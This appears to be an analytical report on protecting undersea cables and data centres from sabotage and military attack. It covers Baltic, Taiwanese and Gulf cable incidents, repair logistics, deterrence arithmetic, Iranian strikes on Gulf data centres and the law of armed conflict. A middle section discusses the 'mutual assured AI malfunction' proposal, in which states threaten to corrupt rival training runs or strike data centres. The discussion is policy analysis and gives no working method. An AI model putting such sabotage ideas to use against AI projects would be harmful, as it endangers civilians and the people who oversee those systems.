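A NATO official also told European Pravda that allied ships outnumber Russian ones by three to one in the command's area. That advantage does little to protect cables, since merchant ships did the damage. *Sweden's role in countering hybrid threats in the Baltic Sea region* (Budginaite-Froehly, 2026) argues that NATO persistently struggles to deter attacks short of war there, despite its military superiority. Faster responses are the more promising part of Baltic Sentry, because they can limit the damage even if they deter nobody.

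### Taiwan's patrols and prosecutions

Taiwan has a similar problem with Chinese-linked ships. In February 2023 two cables to its Matsu islands broke within a week, and Taiwanese officials suspected a Chinese fishing boat and a cargo ship. The islanders relied on a slow microwave link for about 50 days. Taiwan never proved that either ship had acted deliberately.

In January 2025 the coast guard suspected another cargo ship of damaging an international cable off northern Taiwan. Rough seas prevented officers from boarding, and the ship sailed on to South Korea.

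The authorities had more success in the next case. In February 2025 the Togolese-flagged Hong Tai 58, which had a Chinese crew, loitered for several days near a cable between Taiwan and its Penghu islands. It did not answer seven calls from the coast guard. The ship dropped anchor, the cable failed, and the coast guard detained the ship within hours. That June a Taiwanese court sentenced the captain to three years in prison for deliberately damaging the cable. Prosecutors did not charge the other seven crew members.

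The patrol had found the ship days in advance but did not prevent the cable break. It did arrive quickly enough to hold the crew and collect evidence, and because the break was in Taiwan's territorial waters, a trial could go ahead even though the ship flew a Togolese flag. As with the Fitburg, the conviction did not establish whether a government had ordered the damage.

By autumn 2025 Taiwan's coast guard was patrolling around the clock near the island's 24 cables and keeping a blacklist of about a hundred China-linked ships. Coastal radar alerted it when a ship slowed down close to a cable. The blacklist reduces false alarms because officers can concentrate on those ships instead of the thousands that pass Taiwan. But an owner can evade it by renaming a ship, changing its flag or using one with a clean record.

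### The threats to the Gulf's cables

In October 2026 Iranian officials began to openly threaten cables in the Gulf, alongside threats to data centres. On 19 October a spokesman for the Revolutionary Guards pointed out that seven major internet cables cross the Strait of Hormuz. Two Iranian security officials then told Reuters that Iran had detailed plans to attack cables if the United States and Israel attacked it again, according to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes*.

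The effect would differ greatly from place to place. Alan Mauldin of the research firm TeleGeography told Reuters that less than 1% of international bandwidth passes through Hormuz. A user in Paris or Tokyo might not notice if every cable in the strait failed. The Red Sea, where Iran's Houthi allies operate, accounts for about 3% of global demand and around 10% of traffic between regions.

Losing the cables through the Strait of Hormuz would be a national emergency for some Gulf states. Ynetnews' *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering over subsea internet cables after threats, report says* reports that TeleGeography counts six working cables there and says Iraq, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar depend on them entirely for international connections. MarineLink's *Top Five Maritime Threats Across the Gulf* cites a narrower claim from the Israeli maritime intelligence company Windward, that all of these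 countries' undersea routes out of the Gulf pass through the strait. The narrower claim is probably more accurate, because land cables also cross their borders, but it is less clear how much traffic those could carry in an emergency.

If Iran had also cut the cables in March, many of Amazon's customers in Bahrain would probably have been unable to copy their data abroad after the drone strikes.

Windward also reported suspicious movements near cables in the Gulf of Oman. Three tankers under American sanctions and an Iranian fishing boat slowed down, circled or stopped above several cable routes in October. All four switched off their tracking signals at some point, and two of the tankers were empty. The fishing boat stayed above two cables from 21 to 26 October, and one tanker circled another for just over four hours.

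Windward said this behaviour fits ships mapping the cables or laying explosives or mines. Its best evidence is that the ships sailed normally until they reached a cable corridor. But many ships wait in the Gulf of Oman for cargo, and several cables run beneath it, so some would circle above one by chance. Tankers in the area also switch off their signals to avoid attack or hide sanctioned oil. Sidharth Kaushal, a naval specialist at RUSI, said it might be a coincidence or an attempt to show what Iran could do in a war, according to Ynet's Hebrew-language account. An underwater survey could check for mines, but it would take time, and Iran could send another ship the next day.

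Two of the cable systems also serve Iran, which gives it one reason to hesitate to attack them. This may not deter it much in a war, because its government has repeatedly cut its own population off from the internet.

### Repair and rerouting

Operators deal with ordinary breaks by rerouting traffic, often within seconds, and then sending a repair ship. Technicians on shore locate the break by timing a light pulse as it travels there and back. The ship sails there with spare cable, hauls up one end and then the other, joins a new piece between them and lowers the repaired cable to the seabed.

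Cable repair works well in peacetime. The owner of one cable that the Eagle S broke on Christmas Day announced in early January that it had fixed the fault faster than expected. The power cable that the ship also broke was out of service for about six months, because power cables are much heavier and harder to join.

Satta puts the world's fleet of specialised cable ships at 75, probably including many that mainly lay new cables. The fleet is large enough to repair damage from scattered accidents, but a region may have only one or two ships nearby when several cables break at once.

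Suppose a country has six cables that can each carry 5 terabits per second, and it needs 12 terabits per second at busy times. It can lose three cables and still meet that demand. If an enemy cuts all six, the country needs three back. A repair ship arrives after ten days and takes ten days to mend each cable.

| Situation | Full service with one repair ship | With two repair ships | With two repair ships and a 5-terabit land link |
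|---|---|---|---|
| Ships can start at once | Day 40 | Day 30 | Day 20 |
| Permits take 30 days longer | Day 70 | Day 60 | Day 50 |
| Fighting keeps ships away for 90 days longer | Day 130 | Day 120 | Day 110 |

A second repair ship shortens the outage by ten days in every row. That is a quarter of the outage in peacetime, but only a thirteenth if fighting keeps the ships away. The land link also shortens the outage by ten days, but it carries more than 40% of the country's peak traffic from the first day. The government could reserve the link for banks, hospitals and other urgent uses.

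Repair ships often need permission to work in a country's territorial waters, and in a war several authorities may claim the right to give it. Insurers may raise their prices or refuse to cover the ships. In February 2024 the anchor of a cargo ship that the Houthis had hit apparently cut three cables in the Red Sea, and it took about five months to repair the first of them.

One of the Iranian officials told Reuters that Iran would also try to prevent repairs. This could do more harm than cutting extra cables. A repair ship has to stay above a break for days, so it is easier to hit than a tanker that crosses the strait in a few hours, and warships would have to guard it for longer. The threat of attack alone could persuade the owner to keep the ship in port.

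Cable ships have been unable to work safely in the region since the war began, according to UA.News' *Windward tracked Iran-linked tankers near subsea cables*. The consortium behind 2Africa, a cable system whose owners include Meta, has suspended the system's planned extension in the Gulf. The delay leaves the Gulf states with fewer spare routes as the danger grows.

Satta wants the EU to own a fleet of repair ships, because she doubts that commercial companies can provide enough during a confrontation. This makes sense in the Baltic, where ships can usually reach a broken cable and the problem would be having too few of them. In the Strait of Hormuz, an extra repair ship would be of little use until it could enter the strait.

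Gulf states therefore have more reason to spend on land cables that avoid the strait. Microsoft plans to invest over $400 million in undersea and land connections across the Middle East by 2030. Land cables can break too, and they usually need a neighbouring country's permission, but a repair crew can reach a break by truck. Iran would also have to attack a country on land to cut them, which is much harder to pass off as an accident than dragging an anchor over an undersea cable.

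## When protection deters an attacker

Guards, concrete and patrols can prevent an attack if the attacker learns about them and decides not to try. That decision depends on what the attacker expects to gain and lose.

### The attacker's calculation

A calculating attacker stays away when it expects an attack to cost more than it would gain:

**q × V < c + r × R**

Here *q* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *V* is the value of success to the attacker, *c* is the cost of trying, *r* is the chance that someone identifies and punishes the attacker, and *R* is the attacker's loss from that punishment.

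Suppose a hostile government is thinking of hiring saboteurs to burn the transformers of an invented data centre. A long outage would be worth $100 million to the government, and the saboteurs have a 60% chance of causing one. They charge $5 million. Investigators have a 20% chance of tracing the attack to the government, which would then face sanctions that cost it $100 million. The expected gain is $60 million and the expected cost is 5 + 0.2 × 100 = $25 million, so the government attacks unless the defender changes something:

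| Measure | New values | Expected gain ($m) | Expected cost ($m) | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 60 | 25 | Yes |
| Guards | q = 0.3, r = 0.3 | 30 | 35 | No |
| Hardening | q = 0.4, c = 10 | 40 | 30 | Yes |
| Dispersal over four sites | V = 25 per site, q = 0.8 | 20 | 25 | Not on one site |
| Patrols | q = 0.5, r = 0.4 | 50 | 45 | Yes |
| Prosecution and heavier sanctions | R = 150 | 60 | 35 | Yes |
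| Patrols, prosecution and heavier sanctions | q = 0.5, r = 0.4, R = 150 | 50 | 65 | No |

Guards make an attack less likely to succeed, and investigators can question any saboteur the guards catch. Hardening forces the attacker to bring more explosives. Dispersal lowers the value of each site, although each also gets less protection. Patrols may arrive too late to prevent damage but still collect evidence. Spare transformers, which are not in the table, would lower *V* by shortening the outage.

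Heavier punishment adds $10 million to an attacker's expected cost when investigators have a 20% chance of finding the culprit, and $20 million when patrols raise that chance to 40%. A government that increases penalties without improving its investigations may therefore deter few people.

Dispersal deters a campaign less well than a single attack. If the government attacks all four sites, its expected gain is $80 million and it pays the saboteurs $20 million. The chance that investigators trace at least one of the attacks is 1 − 0.8^4, or about 59%. If the sanctions are the same for four attacks as for one, the total expected cost is about $79 million, so the campaign is barely worthwhile.

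Punishment also has to reach whoever decides to attack. The Fitburg convictions sent two crew members to prison without establishing whether a government was involved, so they may deter other crews more than they deter governments. The convictions could still make hiring saboteurs more expensive for a government, because people who expect to go to prison will probably want more money.

Deterrence can be fragile even when it works. In the example, guards deter the government only while a long outage is worth less to it than $35 million ÷ 0.3, or about $117 million. If a crisis made the outage 20% more valuable, the government would attack. Few defenders can estimate that precisely how much an enemy values an outage, and a war can change every number in the calculation.

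Besides threatening a rival or blocking its attack, a defender can reassure it, for example by sharing technology or letting it see what the defender is doing. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, discusses this approach in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Reassurance lowers *V* if the rival would otherwise attack out of fear. It may be particularly useful against covert sabotage, because threats of punishment deter much less when the attacker expects to stay anonymous.

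### Attackers the formula fits badly

Some attackers want publicity, which they can get even if the attack fails. If the attacker in the example valued publicity at $20 million, its expected gain at the guarded site would be $50 million, and guards would no longer deter it. A public trial could add to the reward.

Others misjudge their chances or the damage they would do. Seth Pendley, who plotted to bomb an Amazon data centre, greatly overestimated how much of the internet he would take down. Attackers act on their own estimates of *q* and *V*, so a hidden alarm may help guards catch an intruder but can't deter him. Operators therefore have reason to make some of their protection obvious while keeping its details secret.

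An attacker who accepts death is harder still to deter. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that retaliation has little effect on suicide terrorists, so the defender has to be able to stop them. In the example, an attacker who doesn't fear punishment has only the $5 million cost of trying to consider. Guards would have to cut the chance of success from 60% to below 5% to deter this attacker, whereas cutting it to 30% was enough to deter the government.

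The operators of a one-way attack drone can be hundreds of kilometres away and usually survive. They can still fear punishment, but only if investigators can work out who launched the drone.

### Displacement to softer targets

The formula covers one target at a time, but most attackers can choose between targets. Suppose a second data centre nearby is unguarded. An outage there would be worth $50 million to the hostile government, and the other numbers are the same as before. Attacking it has an expected gain of $30 million and an expected cost of $25 million, for a net value of $5 million. Attacking the first site was worth $35 million, so the government would have chosen that one.

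Once the first site has guards, the government attacks the second. If the damage to the victims equals the value to the attacker, the guards save the first owner $60 million on average but save the country only $30 million. Someone who counted only the savings at the guarded site would therefore estimate twice the real benefit.

When protecting one site pushes an attacker to another, the attacker normally ends up with a target it likes less, since otherwise it would have chosen that target first. The country can still be worse off, for example if the second site runs hospital systems and the first runs a video game.

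Attackers can also change their methods. If a fence and guards keep saboteurs out, they may shoot at the transformers from outside or attack a power line several kilometres away. Ground attacks since 2013 are consistent with this, although the attackers may have preferred to target the power supply anyway. Iran likewise mostly attacked ships outside the American convoys in 1987 and 1988.

Better intelligence and prosecution cause less displacement within a country, because they raise the likelihood or severity of punishment at every site. Doubling *r* at both invented data centres would raise the expected cost of each attack to $45 million. The second site would then be safe without guards. The first site's owner would need to cut the saboteurs' chance of success from 60% to below 45%, rather than to below 25% as before.

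### Why a quiet record proves little

No cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, even though the United States has never said exactly which attacks would trigger retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give this as an example of a vague threat that works. That may be right, but rivals may instead lack the ability to black out the grid, see little to gain from doing so in peacetime, or be saving their access for a war.

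Five years without an attack on a guarded data centre leave a similar puzzle. Suppose its owner considers three explanations equally likely at first:

| Explanation | Chance of an attack each year | Chance of five quiet years | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone wants to attack | 1% | 95% | 33% | 43% |
| The guards deter attackers | 1% | 95% | 33% | 43% |
| Attackers exist and the guards don't deter them | 20% | 33% | 33% | 15% |

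Years without an attack are equally strong evidence that the guards work and that they are unnecessary. More such years would never show which explanation is right, because both predict no attacks.

Comparing attacks on guarded and unguarded sites helps show whether protection deters attackers, but displacement can distort the result. If guards push attackers to the unguarded sites, the comparison will show a large difference even though the total number of attacks hasn't changed. Confessions, intercepted messages and abandoned plots are better evidence because they can reveal why an attacker chose one target over another, but governments often keep such evidence secret.

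An attack doesn't prove that deterrence has failed altogether, because the same guards may have deterred several other attackers whom nobody heard about.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some researchers want the vulnerability of data centres to deter governments from building dangerous AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The argument has five steps:

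1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate the others, and a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Rivals would see either as a threat to their survival.
2. Rivals can detect such a project, because it needs enormous data centres and the companies' secrets are poorly protected against spies.
3. Rivals can disable it. They could start by secretly corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical strikes.
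4. Rivals would rather do this, even at some risk of war, than let the project succeed.
5. Each government knows all this, expects its own project to fail and therefore holds back.

The deterrence condition also applies to deterring a government from building superintelligence. Suppose finishing first is worth 100 to the government, in arbitrary units, and the project costs 20. If sabotage by rivals leaves it a 10% chance of finishing first, the expected gain of 10 is less than the cost, so the government doesn't start. If spending another 5 on burying the computers and keeping spies out raises that chance to 40%, the expected gain of 40 exceeds the total cost of 25, so the government goes ahead.

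Strong protection would therefore weaken the restraint. In their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues compare the problem to missile defence. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences so that each stayed exposed to the other's retaliation. The paper proposes that states reach similar understandings not to fortify AI projects. It also suggests building large data centres in remote places, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

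Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a global halt to frontier AI development, write that the acceptable range of security would be narrow. Security would have to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing advanced AI, but let rival governments see and sabotage each other's progress. They raise the possibility of an international ban on data centres in bunkers or submarines. Such a ban would conflict with the Russian task force's advice to put the most critical data centres underground.

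It would be hard to build a data centre with security in that range. A background check that stops a terrorist from getting a job there may also stop a foreign spy, and a concrete roof protects against drones from any country.

### Red lines and detection

A threat works best if the other side knows what will trigger it. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch, and warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a country could advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that even developers can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and that a model can gain abilities after training.

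Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement is a usable red line. They also argue that red lines don't have to be precise, because courts enforce laws that contain words such as "reasonable" and governments can clarify their positions by talking to each other. The comparison with law is weak, since a judge settles what "reasonable" means and both sides usually accept the ruling, whereas no court could do this for two nuclear powers.

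Even a clear line doesn't help if nobody can tell when it has been crossed. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to design the next model. MIRI considers it plausible that automated research could advance too quickly for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years. If a rival needs two months to detect the project and one to decide what to do, the threat could work on that timeline, but not if the advance takes only weeks.

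Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will persuade governments to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat. Governments could perhaps avoid this problem by agreeing on limited inspections for other reasons, such as keeping AI away from terrorists.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

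Sabotage may only delay a project. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected 11% of those it could have reached. If a similar attack destroyed 11% of the chips in a 90-day training run, the run would finish about 11 days late on the remaining chips. A missile could do much more damage, but in the earlier example, a developer that had stored a checkpoint far away lost only 40 days when a strike destroyed its whole campus.

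Dispersed computing makes the attacker's job harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect that better chips, more efficient methods and training spread over many sites will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. They conclude that threats of sabotage could slow AI development for a while but not stop it permanently. A comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests that states could agree to keep their computing centralised. That would preserve the threat of sabotage, but each government would have to trust that the others had no hidden sites.

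Delay may not be enough to deter anyone if the prize is large. If finishing first were worth 1,000 instead of 100 in the example, even a 10% chance of that would be worth 100, five times the project's cost. MIRI therefore thinks MAIM would have to rely on threats against targets unrelated to AI, which are more likely to lead to war. MIRI acknowledges that a risk-averse government might still hold back.

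Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a related objection, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, that a government that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can still steer a government away from the most dangerous methods and force it to spend money on defence instead of research. This is a reasonable reply, but the claim it supports is more modest than the original claim that each state will restrain itself.

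### Whether anyone would strike

A government also has to be willing to carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Mueller suggests they might not even want to stop American AI companies, because China could let the companies make the breakthroughs and then copy the results.

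Hendrycks and Khoja think attitudes will change as governments understand what is at stake, and compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. The attacks of 2026 are somewhat better evidence that a state would be willing to strike a nuclear power, since Ukraine hit data centres in Russia. The two countries were already at war, however, and Ukraine was retaliating for an earlier strike rather than trying to stop a dangerous AI project.

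The case for striking also depends on how much power superintelligence would bring. The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even very advanced AI could reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. Submarines and mobile launchers would remain hard to find, and nobody could test such an attack beforehand. If he is right, a country that fell behind in AI could still deter an invasion, and would have less reason to risk a war over a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja believe superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Mueller's point about beliefs applies here, because a frightened government might strike even if Fearon is right.

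### When missiles are the only threat left

MAIM is less dangerous if governments can start with quiet sabotage of a rival's AI project and go no further. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that better security could remove this option. AI systems may help companies find and fix weaknesses in their software, while guards and surveillance keep saboteurs out. A government that still wanted to stop the project would then have to threaten missile strikes.

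If a company concealed its most advanced training run, a rival could mistakenly strike a data centre that served ordinary customers, and the country it hit would see an unprovoked attack on its territory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could lead to nuclear escalation, though they note that an unrestrained AI race also carries a risk of nuclear war.

Blocking one method of attack can push an attacker to another, so partial protection could be more dangerous than either very weak or very strong protection. A site that can resist hackers and saboteurs but not missiles leaves a frightened rival to choose between doing nothing and starting a war. The site's owner may overlook this danger because each security measure has reduced the number of intrusions.

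*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MAIM would never reach a stable equilibrium and would make miscalculation more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that unclear information and sudden advances would cause conflict in a race to superintelligence with or without MAIM. This is partly true, but a policy of threatening sabotage gives governments a reason to prepare attacks, and the preparations alone could alarm a rival.

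### The case for protecting the sites

The main argument for protection is that a vulnerable site can tempt an attacker in a crisis. In the example with the hostile government, attacking the unguarded data centre is worthwhile if a long outage is worth more than $42 million to the attacker ($25 million ÷ 0.6). Guards raise this threshold to $117 million, so a crisis has to push the value of an outage almost three times as high to make an attack worthwhile.

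Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. In his view, nuclear peace depended on neither side gaining from a first strike, because enough of the other's weapons would survive to retaliate. He recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States harden, disperse, conceal and actively defend its own projects.

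Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Wildeford and Delaney describe a more confrontational version, in which the United States would add threats of massive retaliation and make its progress hard for China to judge. They admit this would be risky.

Mazarr's plan involves both concealing AI sites and reassuring a rival about what happens inside them, and these aims are in some tension. He assumes that AI will advance gradually and unevenly, so that no government faces a sudden choice between attacking and being dominated. He accepts that governments might behave differently if a single decisive threshold appeared. How AI will advance may be his deepest disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues, and nobody can settle it yet.

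Protection also matters for civilians. The March strikes on Amazon disrupted banks and delivery services. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that data centres become more valuable targets as federal agencies and infrastructure operators come to rely on AI. Building data centres in remote places would put fewer people near an explosion, but an attack could still cut off software that hospitals use. A data centre left unprotected to reassure China would also be exposed to terrorists and other states.

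For now, the case for ordinary protection seems stronger. Armed forces have already attacked data centres, while the restraint that MAIM is supposed to produce is still hypothetical. Fences, drone nets and second cable routes also do little to stop a superpower from disabling a training campus, so owners can add them without undermining MAIM much.

The conflict is greater for deep burial, missile defence and computer security that can keep out the most capable spies. Governments could reserve these protections for data centres that run essential services, and leave the largest training sites open to inspection. But many of the same chips can both run services and train models, so inspectors would also need a way to check that nobody was training a dangerous model in the protected data centres.

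## Protection during a wider war

Guards deterred the hostile government in the earlier example partly because it feared sanctions if investigators traced the attack to it. A government that is already at war has much less to fear from being caught.

### How war changes the attacker's calculation

Suppose the same government goes to war with the data centre's country. It no longer hides its role, so the chance of identification is 100%. But its enemy is already bombing it and blocking its trade, so any extra punishment would cost it only $10 million. A long outage is now worth $200 million to the government, up from $100 million, because it would also hurt the enemy's armed forces.

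If the defences keep the attack's chance of success at 30%, the expected gain is $60 million and the expected cost is $5 million + $10 million = $15 million. A 30% chance was low enough to deter the government in peacetime, but during the wider war the defender would have to get it below 7.5%.

In a wider war, everyone knows who sent the drones, so better investigation doesn't help. The threat of punishment can still deter an attacker that has something left to lose. Countries at war sometimes spare each other's power stations or water plants, and each side's threat to start attacking them can restrain the other. The threat stops working once one side carries it out, or once the attacker expects to lose everything anyway. Ajker Patrika's *Iran Threatens Gulf Oil, Data and AI Infrastructure*, which relays a Guardian report, quotes an adviser to Iran's parliament speaker who called another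 war an "existential threat" and described Iran's strategy as "no red lines". He may have been bluffing, since a government that seems impossible to deter is frightening to attack.

### Iran's reasons for striking data centres

Iran first gave a military reason. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iran's Fars News Agency said the strike in Bahrain was meant to identify the role of such sites in the enemy's military and intelligence work. This explanation is strange, because bombing a data centre would reveal little about what its computers do.

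The American armed forces use Amazon's cloud. Kahn adds that, according to several news organisations, the forces used Claude, an AI model from Anthropic that runs on Amazon's servers, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran. But there is no public evidence that any of this happened in the Gulf. The lawyers Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt point out in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* that American rules generally keep military data in the United States or on its bases. They think any military use of the Gulf sites was more likely to be for running AI close to the fighting than for storing data.

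Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) claims that the cloud that hosted Gulf banks was also processing targeting data. That may be true of Amazon's cloud as a whole, but it doesn't follow that the buildings Iran hit were processing that data. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests that Iran may have wanted to achieve several effects at once, or simply to show what it could do.

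Iranian officials and media have since threatened many more sites:

| Date (2026) | Source of the threat | Target | Stated trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Tasnim, a quasi-official news agency | Dozens of technology sites in the region | The war already under way |
| Late March | Revolutionary Guards | Sites of 18 companies | Further assassinations in Iran |
| 3 April | Military spokesman Ebrahim Zolfaghari | Stargate UAE | American strikes on Iranian power plants |
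| October | Security chief Mohsen Rezaei | Cables, data centres and AI facilities | A return to intense fighting |
| October | Parliament speaker Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf | Gulf backers of certain AI companies | Continued support for those companies |
| 29 November | Rezaei | American-linked data centres in the region | New American strikes |

The Guards claimed that American technology companies were the main element in choosing and tracking assassination targets, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*. The companies they threatened included Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and the Emirati company G42, but also Boeing, Tesla and the bank JP Morgan. They told employees to leave their workplaces and residents within a kilometre to evacuate. Quartz reports that the threat concerned sites in the Middle East, and that Intel, which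 was also on the list, took steps to protect its staff there. Iran had already attacked Amazon's data centres, yet Amazon was not on the list, so companies the Guards hadn't named couldn't assume they were safe.

In the April video, Zolfaghari showed a satellite image of Stargate UAE, the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus. The Next Web (2026) describes this as the first time the Guards had singled out an installation. According to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*, he also threatened similar companies in the region that have American shareholders, a much larger group than the companies that work for the American military.

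The American troops near the campus are at Al Dhafra Air Base, according to NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*. *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus*, in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, presents the choice of a site near the troops as one reason the project became a target. But being near a base doesn't show that a data centre works for it, and this one was still under construction in April.

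By October, Iran's argument was largely economic. Ajker Patrika quotes Rezaei as saying that nobody could attack Iran's economic lifelines and expect the infrastructure behind those attacks to stay immune. At the end of November he told CNN that "the heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet" (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). He predicted an economic crisis worse than the one that began in 1929.

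*Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*, published by Știrile ProTV, reports that about six analysts consulted by CNN doubted this. They expected sustained attacks to seriously harm Gulf economies but not to paralyse global networks. The six Gulf Cooperation Council states have about 115 data centres, a small fraction of the American total. American technology shares could still fall sharply if investors panicked, but that would be far less severe than another Great Depression.

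### Pressure on Washington through the Gulf

Al-Monitor's *From Hormuz to data centers* (2026) interprets the threats as an attempt to turn Iran's vulnerability into leverage, by convincing Washington and its allies that another war would do them too much harm. Gulf governments and companies have invested heavily in AI and have close ties to the Trump administration, so on this view they may urge it not to attack Iran if they fear for their data centres.

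In an October post on X, Ghalibaf told governments, funds and firms in the region to give "no finance, equity, land and energy" to AI companies that he accused of aiding attacks on Iran, according to *Ghalibaf warns regional governments against aiding AI firms*, by the Iranian outlet AhlulBayt News Agency. He warned that those who helped these companies would face "enforcement".

The strategy can work without another strike, but as Al-Monitor points out, Iran has to make a war look too expensive without provoking one. Iran also loses leverage if it carries out the threat, because Gulf investors have less reason to lobby for peace once their data centres are destroyed.

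The UAE has not given in publicly. Its ambassador in Washington wrote in October that its commitments to the United States remained firm, according to EnterpriseAM. Private lobbying would be hard for outsiders to detect. Ajker Patrika reports that President Trump backed away from new attacks on Iran seven times in four months, but he could have done so for many reasons, including the price of oil.

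### Competition for interceptors and ships

While Rezaei was threatening data centres in October, the Houthis were attacking Riyadh's international airport. One attack killed 12 people, and another hit the same terminal the next day, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). A Saudi commander would have struggled to justify moving a missile battery from that airport to a data centre.

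The choice becomes clearer with numbers. Suppose an enemy fires ten missiles at each of five places, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping a missile. As in the earlier drone example, a second shot adds only 16 percentage points. Multiplying these chances by the harm from one hit, in invented points, gives the value of each shot:

| Place | Harm from one hit | Value of first shot | Value of second shot |
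|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 16 | 3.2 |
| Air base | 10 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Power and water plant | 8 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| Port | 5 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Data centre | 3 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

A country with 50 interceptors should use 40 as first shots at the missiles aimed at the city, the base, the plant and the port. The last ten do more good as second shots defending the city than as first shots defending the data centre, so all ten missiles aimed at the data centre get through. With 60 interceptors, the country would use ten to defend the data centre.

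If hospitals depended on the data centre and a hit there did 5 points of harm, defending it would take priority over second shots to defend the city. An operator in a war zone therefore has good reason to tell the government in advance which essential services it hosts.

The example assumes that any battery can defend any place, but each covers only the area around it. It also ignores the links between places. Protecting the power station helps the data centre and every home and hospital on the same grid.

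Data centres also compete with the front line for air defences. An air force that keeps its bases running can destroy enemy launchers, which reduces the number of missiles fired elsewhere. A commander could therefore reasonably defend a base before a civilian site of equal value.

Warships are similarly scarce. A destroyer escorting tankers through the Strait of Hormuz can't also protect a distant port, and it may carry missiles that a coastal city needs too. If the US Navy escorted all normal traffic through the strait, it would have few warships left to protect ships that carry transformers or repair cables.

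Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, has suggested that data centres in the Middle East may need their own missile defence, Kahn reports. A company could buy large interceptors, but the government would probably take them over in a war. The company could more easily keep cheap defences such as drone nets over cooling towers, because they would be of little use to an air base.

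### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict protects civilian buildings from attack. A data centre loses this protection if it becomes a military objective. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, this means that the site makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and that destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the 1977 treaty, but Just Security explains that the same rule binds them as customary law.

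Whether a data centre makes an **effective contribution** depends on the work done there, or the work the armed forces are going to do there. A Pentagon contract held by the owner is not enough by itself. Running military AI or storing intelligence qualifies, but storing park rangers' personnel records does not.

**Definite military advantage** has to be concrete rather than speculative. If the armed forces have copies of their data elsewhere, Just Security considers the advantage of an attack smaller but still definite. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, says the assessment must ignore backups. On both views, a backup abroad does not make a military data centre immune from attack.

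An attacker who doubts whether a site is a military target must treat it as civilian. Even if the site is a military target, the attack must satisfy two more rules. **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of **precautions** requires the attacker to take feasible steps to reduce that harm, such as disabling the military servers with a cyberattack instead of bombing the building.

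| Site | Military objective? | What the attacker must still consider |
|---|---|---|
| Serves only shops, banks and hospitals | No | It must not attack |
| Serves only the armed forces | Yes | Harm to civilians and buildings nearby |
| Cloud site that serves both | Yes, if the military work meets both parts of the test | Harm nearby and, on one view, to the civilian servers inside |
| Trained a military AI model in the past | Not for that reason alone | Whether it is still improving the model |

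Amazon's campus in Indiana helped to train Claude, and The Intercept (2026) asked whether this made it the equivalent of a bomb factory. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, answered that it depends on what the site is being used for when it is attacked. Fine-tuning a model for current military operations could make the site a target.

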